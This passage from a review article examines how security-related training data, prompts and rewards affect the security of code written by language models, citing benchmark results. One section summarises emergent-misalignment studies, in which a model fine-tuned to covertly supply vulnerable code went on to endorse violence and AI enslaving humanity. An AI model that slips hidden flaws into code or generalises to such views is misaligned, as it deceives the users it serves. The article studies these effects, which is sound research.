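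On the other hand, a large model has learned many ways to do the same job and goes through much more post-training, so ordinary flawed files in its pretraining data may matter less. Its remaining mistakes may also be of a different kind. The test functions in these experiments are short and self-contained, and many of Semgrep's findings are a single bad line, such as a call to an outdated encryption method. In the harder tests of leading models, the vulnerabilities come from large projects, where the missing check may depend on code in other files. A scanner that reads one function at a time would miss most of these flaws and leave them in the data.

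No academic group appears to have published a larger removal experiment in 2026. The closest result is a commercial claim from Sonar, which sells code analysers and now offers a service that repairs and filters training data for coding models. In *Announcing SonarSweep*, Shaukat, the company's chief executive, says that models fine-tuned on the treated data produced up to 67% fewer vulnerabilities and up to 42% fewer bugs, with no loss of function. These are best-case figures, and even if they were confirmed, they would not show the effect of removal alone, because the service also repairs code.

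### The scanner as filter and as judge

Improta and colleagues used Semgrep both to clean the training data and to score the output, which makes the test partly circular. If a filter removes every function that breaks a certain rule, a model trained on the rest should break that rule less often and so score better. The score doesn't measure flaws for which Semgrep has no rule. Those might have stayed as common, or even become more common if the model replaced a flaw Semgrep detects with one it doesn't.

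One of the paper's examples shows why fewer Semgrep warnings may not mean safer code. The task is to create a hashed column from the identification number of a vehicle listing. Hashing turns a value into a fixed-length code that is hard to reverse. The copy of the model trained on the full set used MD5, an old method that Semgrep flags as insecure. The copy trained on the cleaned set used the newer SHA-256, so Semgrep counts one fewer vulnerability. But a listing number isn't really secret, so the change may protect nobody. If the column held passwords, SHA-256 on its own would still be a poor choice, because it is so fast that an attacker can try billions of guesses. Semgrep's rule against MD5 wouldn't flag that code either.

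Improta and colleagues checked 400 of Semgrep's findings by hand. Two of them examined the findings, a third settled disagreements, and they judged 97.75% correct. False alarms were therefore rare in this sample, which covered all kinds of issues and not just security. The check doesn't measure how many problems Semgrep missed, because nobody examined the functions it had passed.

Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, examined both kinds of error. They reviewed 1,080 programs written by language models and found 61% of them secure. Semgrep classified 60% as secure and CodeQL 80%. Semgrep's total was close to theirs, but its classifications of individual programs matched theirs only 65% of the time. CodeQL's matched 61% of the time, the same rate as classifying every program as secure.

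These figures allow a rough estimate of how well the two tools would work as filters, if the match rates cover all 1,080 programs:

| For every 100 programs | No filter | Semgrep | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure programs kept | 61 | 43 | 51 |
| Insecure programs kept | 39 | 17 | 29 |
| Insecure share of what is kept | 39% | 28% | 36% |

Both filters help, as the formula in the previous section predicts. But Semgrep removes 18 secure programs along with 22 insecure ones, and CodeQL changes very little. These programs are not from GitHub, and scanners may do better or worse on code that is.

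A scanner's measured detection rate depends heavily on where the test cases come from. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that scanners flagged only about 5% of the insecure programs on one benchmark but 80 to 94% on another that was built from scanner findings. The second benchmark favours flaws that scanners can detect, and a data-cleaning experiment has the same bias if it scores its results with the scanner it used to filter the training data.

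Most scanners can't detect some kinds of flaw. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) notes that several of the 25 most dangerous entries in the CWE catalogue are difficult to detect with a tool like CodeQL, so it adds a language model as a second judge. The clearest examples are failures to enforce business rules, such as the missing check on customers' orders described earlier.

A filter that relies on a security scanner can also remove safe code, because some programs have to do things that scanners flag. A tool for system administrators, for example, has to run shell commands. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* found that models given an analyser's warnings tended to follow them even when the task required the flagged behaviour, which broke the program. A filter could cause similar failures by removing most examples of running shell commands, including the careful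 ones, because the model would have few to learn from for tasks that require them.

A language model could do the filtering instead. *SoK* compared judges on translated code using F1 scores, which combine the share of flaws a judge finds with the share of its reports that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.875, CodeQL 0.090 and Semgrep 0.040. On another set of C and C++ functions, the language models scored only 0.61 to 0.66, so they are not dependable judges either. Running one over billions of files would also cost far more than running a scanner.

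A better experiment would clean the training data with a scanner, then run known attacks against the code the trained model writes, as Wu and colleagues do with finished models. It would report the flaws the scanner can detect separately from the rest. If the imitation argument is right, the detectable flaws should become less common and the rest should not change, but so far there is evidence only for the drop in detectable flaws.

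### Showing the flaw in the prompt instead

Training a model twice is expensive, and outsiders can't retrain a commercial model. The *SoK* experiment mentioned earlier put the flawed example in the prompt instead. The researchers drew 200 functions covering 75 types of weakness from a collection of real vulnerabilities in C and C++, each in a vulnerable and a patched version. They showed six models one version or the other and asked for a new function with a different purpose in the same programming style. A language model then judged whether the new function had the same type of weakness.

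| Model | Flawed after patched example | Flawed after vulnerable example | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.5% | 46.5% | 0.92 |
| o3 | 40.5% | 45.0% | 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 53.0% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.5% | 49.0% | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-235B | 45.5% | 48.0% | 0.69 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 47.5% | 50.5% | 0.62 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the choice of example had no effect. None of the six p-values is close to the usual threshold of 0.05, and *SoK* concludes that models do not learn vulnerabilities from such exposure. Three other wordings of the prompt gave similar results, including one that told the model to use exactly the same coding patterns.

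That conclusion is too firm. With 200 functions in each group, a model's rate would have to rise by about ten percentage points to count as significant, so the experiment could easily miss an effect of three or four points. In all six comparisons, the rate was higher after the vulnerable examples. In total, the models wrote 545 flawed functions out of 1,200 after the patched examples and 584 out of 1,200 after the vulnerable ones. If the trials were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in nine, so this is weak evidence of a small effect.

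*SoK* also concludes that patched examples bring no benefit. The experiment can't show this, because every model saw either a vulnerable or a patched function, leaving no group without an example for comparison. The patched examples might have slightly lowered the rate of vulnerable code, or the vulnerable ones might have raised it. The judge's instructions also named the type of weakness to look for, which may have made it report the flaw more often in both groups. This could partly explain why nearly half of the functions failed even after a patched example, and such errors tend to hide a real difference between groups.

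Even a flawless version of this experiment would be weak evidence about the effect of removing insecure code from training data. An example in the prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, and its influence ends with the conversation, whereas training changes the weights. As noted earlier, even a few deliberately planted files can steer a model through training, and a common flaw appears in the data thousands of times. The single function in the prompt also has to compete with habits the model already has. The researchers attribute the steady rate of flaws to such entrenched behaviour. If they are right, the result fits the imitation argument quite well, since training is the most likely source of those habits.

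## Experiments that add security knowledge to coding models

If a model writes vulnerabilities because it doesn't understand them, teaching it about vulnerabilities should make its code safer. Researchers have tested this since 2023, mostly on models with between one and eight billion parameters, and extra training on security material usually raises the share of secure programs. But both the recognition argument and the imitation argument can explain this result, because the training material almost always includes repaired code. The model may have learned why the old version was dangerous, or it may just have more good code to copy. A few experiments help separate the two explanations, and they suggest that most of the improvement comes from the good code.

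### Training on the tokens that a repair changed

He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, trained on pairs of functions from before and after real security repairs. The two versions are nearly identical. In the customer search, for example, the joined query and the parameterised one read the same table and filter on the same column, and differ only in how the name gets into the command. Ordinary training raises the probability of every token in an example, so it would mostly reinforce code that both versions share. He and Vechev's method, SVEN, compares the two versions and trains mainly on the tokens that differ.

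SVEN learns two prefixes, short sequences of numbers that steer the model when they precede the prompt, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. One prefix steers the model towards the repaired versions of the code and the other towards the vulnerable ones. A separate part of the training keeps predictions for unchanged code close to the original model's. In a 2.7-billion-parameter model, the secure prefix raised the share of generated programs that were secure from 59.1% to 92.3%, and the vulnerable prefix lowered it to 36.8%. The same examples could therefore make the model's code more or less secure, depending on which version in each pair the prefix was trained to favour.

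SafeCoder, which He, Vero and colleagues (2024) describe in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, changes the weights themselves. It has five steps:

1. Search project histories for changes that repair a vulnerability. According to Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2025), in *Secure-Instruct*, 145 million changes yielded 1,211 candidates, and manual checking and balancing cut these to 465 pairs covering 23 CWE types.
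2. Have a language model write an instruction that describes what each function does. Every pair then becomes a task with a good answer and a bad one.
3. Compare the two versions and mark the tokens that changed.
4. Train the model to make the marked tokens of the repaired version more likely and those of the vulnerable version less likely.
5. Mix in ordinary programming tasks, so that the model doesn't get worse at programming.

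The fourth step minimises this loss:

$$L = -\sum_{t \in S} \log P(s_t \mid s_{<t}) \;-\; \sum_{t \in V} \log\bigl(1 - P(v_t \mid v_{<t})\bigr)$$

Here *s* is the repaired program, *v* is the vulnerable one, and *S* and *V* are the positions of their changed tokens. Both probabilities also depend on the instruction. If the model gives a vulnerable token a probability of 0.9, that token adds 2.3 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1 it adds only 0.1, so training makes the model less likely to produce the specific tokens that introduce the flaw.

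He, Vero and colleagues reported that SafeCoder improved security by about 30%. Li and colleagues tested two of the released models on their own benchmark and found that the share of secure code rose from 47.6% to 60.6% for CodeLlama-7B and from 51.5% to 60.4% for Mistral-7B.

These figures count a program as secure whether or not it works. Shi and Zhang (2025), in *RESCUE*, applied SafeCoder's training to three newer models and measured function as well. They used CodeGuard+, a set of 94 programming tasks with both functional tests and CodeQL checks:

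| Model | Secure | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.3% → 74.0% | 83.3% → 75.1% | 51.2% → 56.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 65.1% → 68.6% | 86.8% → 81.7% | 59.7% → 60.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.7% → 69.4% | 82.8% → 72.4% | 53.7% → 52.4% |

All three models look safer in the first column, but only one improved much in the last. The DeepSeek model's score on BigCodeBench, a harder test of general programming, also fell from 39.5% to 14.8%. In *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B in the same way and found an even sharper contrast. The share of its code that CodeQL rated secure rose from 75.9% to 87.2% on one test, while the share of its C and C++ programs that both worked and were secure fell from 28.9% to 19.2% on another.

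The pairs may not have caused all of this. These newer models had already received extensive post-training, and another round of training on older material could have undone some of its effects.

### Secure examples with and without their vulnerable versions

Real repairs are scarce and unevenly spread across types of security flaw. SafeCoder's search found 71 examples of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run code in another visitor's browser, but only one of a program setting the wrong access permissions. Li and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write training examples based on the descriptions and sample code in the CWE catalogue.

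They built two datasets. For the first, the models wrote 1,560 deliberately vulnerable programs, and two static analysers, CodeQL and SonarQube, both detected the flaw in 475 of them. The models then tried five times to repair each of the 475. Another scan and a filter for programs too similar to the test tasks left 856 pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs. For the second dataset, the models wrote secure code without first writing a vulnerable version. This produced 15,600 programs that passed both scanners, at a cost of about $224.

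Li and colleagues trained copies of four small models on each dataset. They also trained copies on a random part of the secure-only set that was about as large as the set of pairs. The table gives the share of programs in which CodeQL found no vulnerability, with 100 programs for each of 93 tasks:

| Model | No extra training | 856 pairs | 865 secure programs | 15,600 secure programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
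| CodeLlama-7B | 47.6% | 64.4% | 61.9% | 69.8% |
| CodeGen2-7B | 48.8% | 49.0% | 49.1% | 57.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.5% | 61.3% | 62.0% | 66.4% |
| StarCoder-1B | 55.4% | 63.4% | 66.2% | 67.5% |

The two middle columns average 59.5% with pairs and 59.8% without, so showing the model the vulnerable half of each pair added no measurable benefit. Additional secure examples did help, and they are much easier to produce than verified pairs.

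This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing flaws, though, because the training differed in other ways. The copies trained on pairs also used SafeCoder's special loss and a set of general programming tasks, while the others appear to have had ordinary training on secure code alone. The pairs covered only 25 types of weakness, compared with 44 for the secure programs. Seeing the flaws may have helped somewhat, but the narrower coverage may have cancelled the benefit. A better test would train one copy on the 856 pairs and another on only their repaired halves, with everything else the same.

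CodeQL also helped select the training data and then scored the results, so this experiment has the same circularity as those with cleaned corpora. Li and colleagues checked 291 programs that CodeQL had passed and judged them all secure. They also used another benchmark, CWEval, which runs functional and security tests instead of a scanner. On its 119 tasks, the share of CodeLlama-7B's programs that both worked and were secure rose from 8.9% to 22.9% with either dataset. Mistral-7B's share rose from 12.5% to 17.9% when trained on pairs and to 18.3% when trained on secure programs. The other two models gained at most 1.3 percentage points.

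Some of that improvement has nothing to do with security. The original models had little or no training in following instructions, and CodeLlama-7B's score on HumanEval, which doesn't test security, rose from 25.5% to about 35%. No copy was trained only on ordinary programming tasks, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain on CWEval came from learning about security. Training on the pairs also lowered the HumanEval scores of two models, CodeGen2-7B (from 15.3% to 8.1%) and StarCoder-1B (from 11.7% to 6.7%).

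These results favour the imitation argument, at least for writing code. The training on secure programs included no vulnerable examples and no explanation of what made the code secure, yet the models improved about as much. Security knowledge was needed earlier, when GPT-4o, Claude and the two scanners produced and checked the examples. A developer could in principle withhold vulnerability material from one model and still train it to write secure code, using examples from another model that was trained on that material. Li and colleagues didn't test whether the resulting model could spot flaws in somebody else's program.

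### Practice in finding and repairing flaws

Quan and colleagues also began with vulnerable code, but took it from real projects. In their Vul2Safe process, DeepSeek-R1 repaired vulnerable C and C++ functions over several rounds, reviewing its own work. The researchers screened the results with CodeQL and human spot checks, then turned them into 2,500 tasks of three kinds: find the vulnerability, repair it, or write secure code from a description. The descriptions don't mention security, and some steer towards an unsafe approach.

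Their training method, SRCode, has two stages. The model first learns from worked examples of finding and repairing vulnerabilities. It then writes code itself and receives a reward for each token:

$$r_j = r^{\text{orig}}_j + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[t_j \in T] + \frac{r_{\text{global}}}{L}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{program is vulnerable}]$$

The first term is the score from a general reward model. The teacher, a much larger model, marks the set *T* of tokens that implement security measures, such as a check that an index lies within an array, and each of these tokens gets a reward of *α* = 0.2. If the teacher finds a vulnerability anywhere in the code, it also assigns a negative penalty, *r*<sub>global</sub>, which is spread evenly over all *L* tokens because a vulnerability is often something missing, such as a check, which leaves no specific tokens to penalize.

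When the entire program gets a single score, the few tokens that make it secure receive the same feedback as hundreds that don't affect security. In an example from Quan and colleagues, the program has to read an array index from a text and return −1 if the index is invalid. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote the right check, but its code shut down the whole program when the check failed, so anyone could stop the service by sending a bad index. After training with rewards for individual tokens, the model wrote the same check, and its code correctly returned −1 for an invalid index.

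They also removed parts of the training to see what each contributed. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

| Training | Works and is secure (CWEval, C/C++) | Secure (CodeLMSec) | Secure (CyberSecEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 75.9% | 61.9% |
| Finding and repairing | 32.7% | 85.9% | 68.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 26.9% | 84.5% | 65.8% |
| Finding and repairing, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 30.8% | 83.9% | 66.8% |
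| Reinforcement learning with token rewards | 34.6% | 86.7% | 67.3% |
| Finding and repairing, then token rewards | 38.5% | 88.7% | 74.8% |

The second row is the best evidence for the recognition argument in these experiments. The model trained only on finding and repairing vulnerabilities, but it also got better at writing secure code from scratch. However, repairing a vulnerability involves writing secure code, so imitation could also explain the improvement.

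In another test, they left out the repair tasks, so the model practised only finding vulnerabilities before it moved on to token rewards. It scored 83.2% on CodeLMSec, lower than the 86.7% it reached with token rewards and no preparation. Learning to recognise flaws doesn't seem to have helped this model avoid them, at least until it also practised fixing them. However, the difference is small and CodeLMSec relies on CodeQL, so this one result is weak evidence.

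The sample is small in the first column as well. Nearly all the C and C++ scores that Quan and colleagues report correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 52, which would make the rise from 28.9% to 38.5% a gain of five tasks. The gain is more believable because the share of working and secure Python programs also rose, from 45.0% to 54.2%, even though the training examples were in C and C++. A model that had only memorised repairs to C code would have gained little in Python, which manages memory automatically and tends to have different flaws. Programming skill didn't suffer, as the score on HumanEval Pro, a harder version of HumanEval, rose from 65.9% to 69.5%.

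Rewarding secure code directly produced the largest gain in the table. Training a model to find and repair flaws raised its CWEval score by 3.8 points, and adding token rewards then raised it by another 5.8. This fits the prediction that a model with knowledge of its flaws benefits more from an incentive to avoid them than from further explanations. But the token rewards also add knowledge, since they identify exactly which tokens matter.

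### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

A developer can also give a model security advice with each task instead of changing its training. Shi and Zhang built a system that does this automatically. They had GPT-4o condense 704 real vulnerabilities and their repairs into a short guideline for each type of weakness, and they cut the repaired code down to the lines that mattered for security.

For each task, the model first writes a rough draft and a guess at what could go wrong. The system uses the draft, its library functions, and the guess to find the most relevant guideline and secure example. The model then writes the final program with these in its prompt. Across six models, the average share of programs on CodeGuard+ that both worked and were secure rose from 57.8% to 64.1%.

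Shi and Zhang also tested what happens without the condensing, which shows what kind of material helps:

| In the prompt | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 59.7% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| Task and raw vulnerability records | 55.6% | 53.9% | 45.3% |
| Task and shortened secure example | 63.3% | 63.9% | 51.4% |
| Task, shortened secure example and guideline | 65.6% | 64.8% | 56.2% |

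Raw records of past vulnerabilities made two of the three models worse, probably because most of each record concerns some other program. A short guideline with a clean example helped all three. This supports ShayBenMoshe's view that developers don't need a list of old CVEs to write safe code, though GPT-4o needed real cases to write the guidelines. CWE descriptions alone may not be enough, since Shi and Zhang cite the SafeCoder experiments as finding that including them in the prompt doesn't significantly improve security.

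*SEEK* describes a newer system of this kind and tests it on five models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-35B. The system stores 964 real repairs in a network built on the CWE catalogue, which links each type of weakness to broader and narrower types. A planning model reads the task, predicts which weaknesses the task might lead to, and searches only the relevant part of the network. Another step discards unsuitable results before the coding model sees them.

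On CodeGuard+, the share of Gemma 4's programs that both worked and were secure rose from 64.7% to 77.4%, and the other four models gained between 4.5 and 8.3 percentage points. The share of programs that worked, whether or not they were secure, fell by between 0.2 and 6.0 points across the five models. Searching the same repairs without the network raised Gemma 4's share of working and secure programs to 73.4%, so most of its gain came from having access to the repairs.

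*SEEK* also reports a score of 85.2% on 23 tasks whose type of weakness has no stored repair, and takes this as a sign that the method generalises. But it doesn't give Gemma 4's score on the same tasks without help. Scores were perfect for nine of the 13 weakness types, so these tasks may be easy.

Both systems show that a developer can supply security knowledge after training. A developer could therefore remove vulnerability material from the training data and put the defensive part back into the prompt, but the results may not hold for a model filtered this way. The models in these experiments were all pretrained on material about vulnerabilities, so the prompt may only have triggered knowledge they already had. A two-line guideline might help less if the model had no such knowledge. The system also needs a way to identify what to look up. In Shi and Zhang's system, the coding model itself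 predicts what could go wrong, which a thoroughly filtered model could not do well.

The design in *SEEK* avoids the second problem. Gemma 4 does the planning and selecting for all five coding models, so a filtered model could write the code while an unfiltered model decides which advice the filtered one needs. Nobody appears to have tried this. If the filtered model were public, an attacker could use the prompt in the same way.

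### Models that know more about security but write worse code

IBM researchers trained the CyberPal 2.0 models on a large collection of security questions and worked answers, covering attack patterns, weaknesses, detection and defence. The eight-billion-parameter version matches descriptions of vulnerabilities to the right CWE type 86% of the time, compared with 63% for the standard model of the same size. If this knowledge led to secure code, the CyberPal 2.0 models should write very secure code.

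The cybersecurity models in *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* scored lower on secure coding than the standard models in all four comparisons, by between 3.5 and 8.6 percentage points, though the scores were described earlier as close. The eight-billion-parameter version, which was much better than its standard counterpart at classifying vulnerabilities, scored 70.9% on secure coding, compared with 79.6% for the standard model.

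Most of these comparisons are unfair to CyberPal because the standard models had extra safety training, while its three smaller models started from raw pretrained versions and learned only security tasks. The 20-billion-parameter comparison is more informative because the researchers built that CyberPal model from the same model they compared it with. Its score fell from 69.4% to 65.9%, the smallest loss of the four. The security training may therefore have done some harm, though the larger gaps probably reflect the safety training that the smaller CyberPal models lacked. A great deal of extra knowledge about vulnerabilities didn't make the code more secure in any of the four comparisons.

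Training a model to write secure code can also make it more useful to attackers. *Data is All You Need (Almost)* (Zeng, Dabas and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Hokie Tokie, Virginia Tech's team in the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, where some teams build coding models and others try to break them. A model could lose points by writing vulnerable code or by helping with a malicious request, such as one for ransomware. Over successive rounds, the team found that optimising only for secure code could make the model worse at recognising and refusing malicious requests, and that optimising only for refusals could make its code less secure.

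The lost ability was recognising bad intentions in a user, which is a different skill from recognising a vulnerability in a program. A model trained on tens of thousands of examples in which the right answer is a carefully written program plausibly learns to answer every request that way, including a request for malware. Zeng and colleagues addressed this by training on examples of both secure coding and refusal, and by combining specialised versions of the model. Their final dataset has about 45,000 examples on avoiding vulnerabilities, 17,000 on refusing malicious requests, and 55,000 on ordinary programming and on not refusing harmless questions. The team came first in the second tournament.

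### Insecure code with and without an explanation

Training a model on vulnerable code can also make it give harmful answers on topics unrelated to programming. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with Python code and the assistant supplies vulnerable code without saying so. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were clearly harmful. Some recommended violence, and others said that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no clearly harmful answers to these questions.

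The researchers also trained a version on the same vulnerable programs, but with requests in which the user explained that they needed insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. This model gave almost no harmful answers, and a version trained on secure code gave none. The first model therefore turned bad because of the role the vulnerable code played in the conversation, not because of the code itself. Giving a teacher the insecure code they asked for is helpful, but slipping a hidden flaw into code for someone who asked for help is a kind of betrayal, and the first model seems to have generalised from that.

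Other groups have reproduced the effect, although insecure code is a fairly weak way to cause it. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. These models gave harmful answers up to 40% of the time, compared with about 6% for a 32-billion-parameter coding model trained on insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore an affected model.

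In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) turned the classroom result into a training technique. They gave the training examples an instruction that openly asked for the bad behaviour, then tested the model without the instruction. The harmful behaviour spread much less than after training on the unaltered examples.

These results don't show that insecure code should be removed from pretraining data. In the fine-tuning experiment, every example was a flawed answer to somebody who wanted help. The code for an old web shop on GitHub contains the same kinds of flaw, but its programmer wasn't deceiving anyone, and it is mixed in with millions of other files. The classroom result is about answers to ordinary questions, so it doesn't show that a model trained this way writes secure code when nobody has asked for a flaw.

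SVEN, SafeCoder and the repair tasks of Quan and colleagues all use vulnerable code, but each marks it as the version to avoid. In the later stages of training, the examples to worry about are assistant answers that contain a flaw but are presented as good work. Collections of programming answers written by older models probably contain many of these. A static analyser would find some, but a topic classifier would miss nearly all of them and instead remove the examples that teach which code is vulnerable.

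## Whether models use the security knowledge they have

The recognition argument depends on the unstated assumption that a model will avoid writing vulnerabilities it knows about. If models often fail to apply this knowledge, security material in the training data improves the security of their code less than the argument implies. Researchers can test the assumption by asking a model to review code it has just written, or by reminding it about security before it starts.

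### Flaws with a mathematical proof

Dominik Blain and Maxime Noiseux, the founders of the security company Cobalt AI, ran the review test in *Broken by Default*. They first measured how often models write flawed code by giving seven models 500 everyday programming requests, 100 in each of five areas: memory allocation, integer arithmetic, authentication, cryptography, and input from outside the program. One request was for a C function that reads a given number of integers and returns them as an array.

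They checked the 3,500 resulting programs with their company's own tool, COBALT. It combines a static analyser with Z3, a solver that searches for values satisfying a set of mathematical conditions. For the missing overflow check described earlier, it works like this:

1. The analyser finds a suspicious pattern, such as a request for memory for *n* integers of four bytes each, with no check on *n*.
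2. COBALT turns the danger into a formula. A 32-bit number wraps round at 2³², so the program receives too little memory if

$$4n \bmod 2^{32} < n$$

3. Z3 looks for a value of *n* that satisfies the formula. One solution is 2³⁰ + 1. Multiplied by four, it gives 2³² + 4, which wraps round to 4. The program gets room for one integer and then tries to store more than a billion.

COBALT found vulnerabilities in 55.8% of the programs. It backed 1,055 of its findings with a proof of this kind, and the rest rely on pattern matching alone. The share of vulnerable programs ranged from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. It was 87% for integer arithmetic and 25% for cryptography.

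These rates probably overstate the practical danger. The proof covers only the formula, not any limit that the rest of the program might place on *n*. On an ordinary 64-bit computer, C usually does this multiplication with 64-bit numbers, so the value above wouldn't wrap round. Blain and Noiseux did build attacks for seven selected findings, and six worked. But they have a commercial interest in the result and didn't test whether the programs did what they were supposed to do.

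### What models detect in their own code

Blain and Noiseux ran two more tests on a smaller set of 50 requests and five models. In one, they added an instruction to follow security best practices and guard against integer overflow. In the other, they gave each model its own programs with proven flaws and asked for a security review.

| Model | Flawed, no instruction | Flawed, with instruction | Flawed programs detected in review |
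|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 66% | 54% | 17 of 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 70% | 14 of 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 60% | 14 of 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 62% | 13 of 19 |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 58% | 12 of 18 |
| All five | 64.8% | 60.8% | 70 of 89 |

The instruction lowered the average by four percentage points, or ten programs out of 250, which could easily be chance. Yet the models detected 78.7% of the flawed programs when asked to review them. So in 70 of the 250 cases, or 28%, a model wrote a flawed program that it could identify as vulnerable.

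Security knowledge affects a model's output only when something in the prompt makes it relevant. A request for a function that reads integers gives the model no reason to consider an enormous value of *n*, whereas a request for a security review gives it the finished code and tells it to look for such problems.

However, every program in the review test was flawed, so a model that called all code vulnerable would have scored 100%. Mistral Large's perfect score may partly reflect this. The abstract also compares the 78.7% with the 55.8% from the larger test, which used a different set of models. The reviewers included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, but not the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 that appears in the main results. For the five reviewing models, the corresponding rate of flawed code is 64.8%.

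### Reminders on larger programs

*BAXBENCH* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tested reminders on harder tasks and also measured how much they reduced the amount of working code. In each task, a model writes the entire backend of a web application, the part that runs on the server. The benchmark has 28 applications, such as a forum and a shopping cart, each to be written in 14 software frameworks, which makes 392 tasks. Each program goes through functional tests and then a series of attacks written by security experts.

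They compared three prompts. One didn't mention security, another told the model to follow security best practices, and the last named every vulnerability the experts expected in that application and explained how to avoid it. A real user could rarely write the last one. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 351 of the tasks, with the final column calculated from the other two:

| Prompt | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working programs |
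|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 53.6% | 32.9% | 61% |
| General reminder | 45.5% | 34.5% | 76% |
| List of vulnerabilities | 41.0% | 35.4% | 86% |

Reminders produced a gain of only 2.5 points in the middle column. The improvement in the last column is much larger, but most of it came from more programs not working at all, which left fewer working programs that were vulnerable. Some of these programs may have failed because the model made a mistake in a security measure it added. In BaxBench's calculator task, for example, the easy solution is to run the visitor's text as code, which gives the right answer to "3 + 4 − 2" but also lets a visitor take over the server. A safe version has to check the text first. Secure solutions to this task were about 15% longer than insecure ones, compared with 5% across all tasks.

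The general reminder is the better test of unused knowledge, because it doesn't tell the model what to look for. Vero and colleagues found that this reminder considerably raised the share of programs that both worked and were secure for o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, three reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The other models tested with reminders showed no significant gain. Vero and colleagues conclude that the models may already know how to write secure code, and that later training needs to steer them towards using that knowledge.

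Newer models do much better on BaxBench. In *AUTOBAXBUILDER* (2025), von Arx, Mündler and colleagues report that Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote working code for 81% of the tasks and working, secure code for 60%. They left out attacks that exhaust a server's resources because these often gave misleading results. They also created 40 new applications, many of them larger. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's code worked 83% of the time on these, but was both working and secure only 36% of the time.

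The way they made the new tasks also provides evidence about detection. Four models, including GPT-5, wrote sample programs, and GPT-5 then looked for vulnerabilities in them and wrote attacks. For each attack, GPT-5 also modified a sample program to repair or introduce the vulnerability, without seeing the attack's code. The researchers kept an attack only if it succeeded against the vulnerable version and failed against the safe one. They also tried the process on BaxBench's original applications, checked all 71 resulting attacks by hand, and found only one unsound. These attacks had already passed automatic checks, so the figure doesn't give GPT-5's raw error rate. But it shows that a leading model of 2025 could find, exploit and repair the kinds of flaw that such models leave in their own code. The review test in *Broken by Default* could not establish this because it had no safe programs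 for comparison.

Commercial tests suggest that the content of the reminder matters. In April 2025, ITPro's *Want to supercharge your vibe coding skills?* reported a small test by Backslash Security. Security-focused prompts raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 6 to 10 out of 10, while GPT-4o's code remained vulnerable to eight of the ten flaws tested. Secure Code Warrior, a company that sells secure-coding training, has since tested more than 30 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It reports that vague instructions did little, while curated security rules cut its measure of risk by up to 70%. The rules reduced risk by an average of 54% in the safer half of the models and 34% in the other half. If rules mainly filled gaps in knowledge, the less safe models might be expected to gain more. These figures need independent confirmation because the company's own rules were among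 those it tested.

### Training a model to consider security unprompted

If a model writes safer code when a prompt makes it think about security, a developer could train it to do so without the prompt. Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *SecPI*, did this with four open reasoning models of 14 to 70 billion parameters. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model searches a general collection of programming tasks for ones where a solution could have a security flaw. This gave 1,327 tasks, all in Python.
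2. DeepSeek-R1 solves each task under a special security prompt. The prompt tells it to list CWE types that might apply, draft the program, check the draft for each weakness, and revise it. The prompt doesn't say which weaknesses are relevant.
3. The researchers remove the security prompt and train the target model on the plain task, followed by DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and program.

The trained model therefore learns to produce the security analysis in response to an ordinary request. The table shows the results for QwQ 32B, the model that improved most. The first three columns come from CWEval, the benchmark with functional and security tests, and the last comes from LiveCodeBench, a test of general programming.

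| Version of QwQ 32B | Works and is secure | Secure share of working programs | Relevant weaknesses mentioned in its reasoning | General programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 48.2% | 57.5% | 14.5% | 59.4% |
| General reminder | 54.1% | 66.1% | 21.7% | 57.6% |
| Special security prompt | 60.7% | 77.6% | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| After training, no reminder | 62.2% | 87.5% | 51.8% | 52.6% |

By default, the model's reasoning mentioned only about one in seven of the weaknesses relevant to the task. Both prompts raised that share without naming any weaknesses, and the code became more secure. This is nearly direct evidence that the model had knowledge it didn't use by default.

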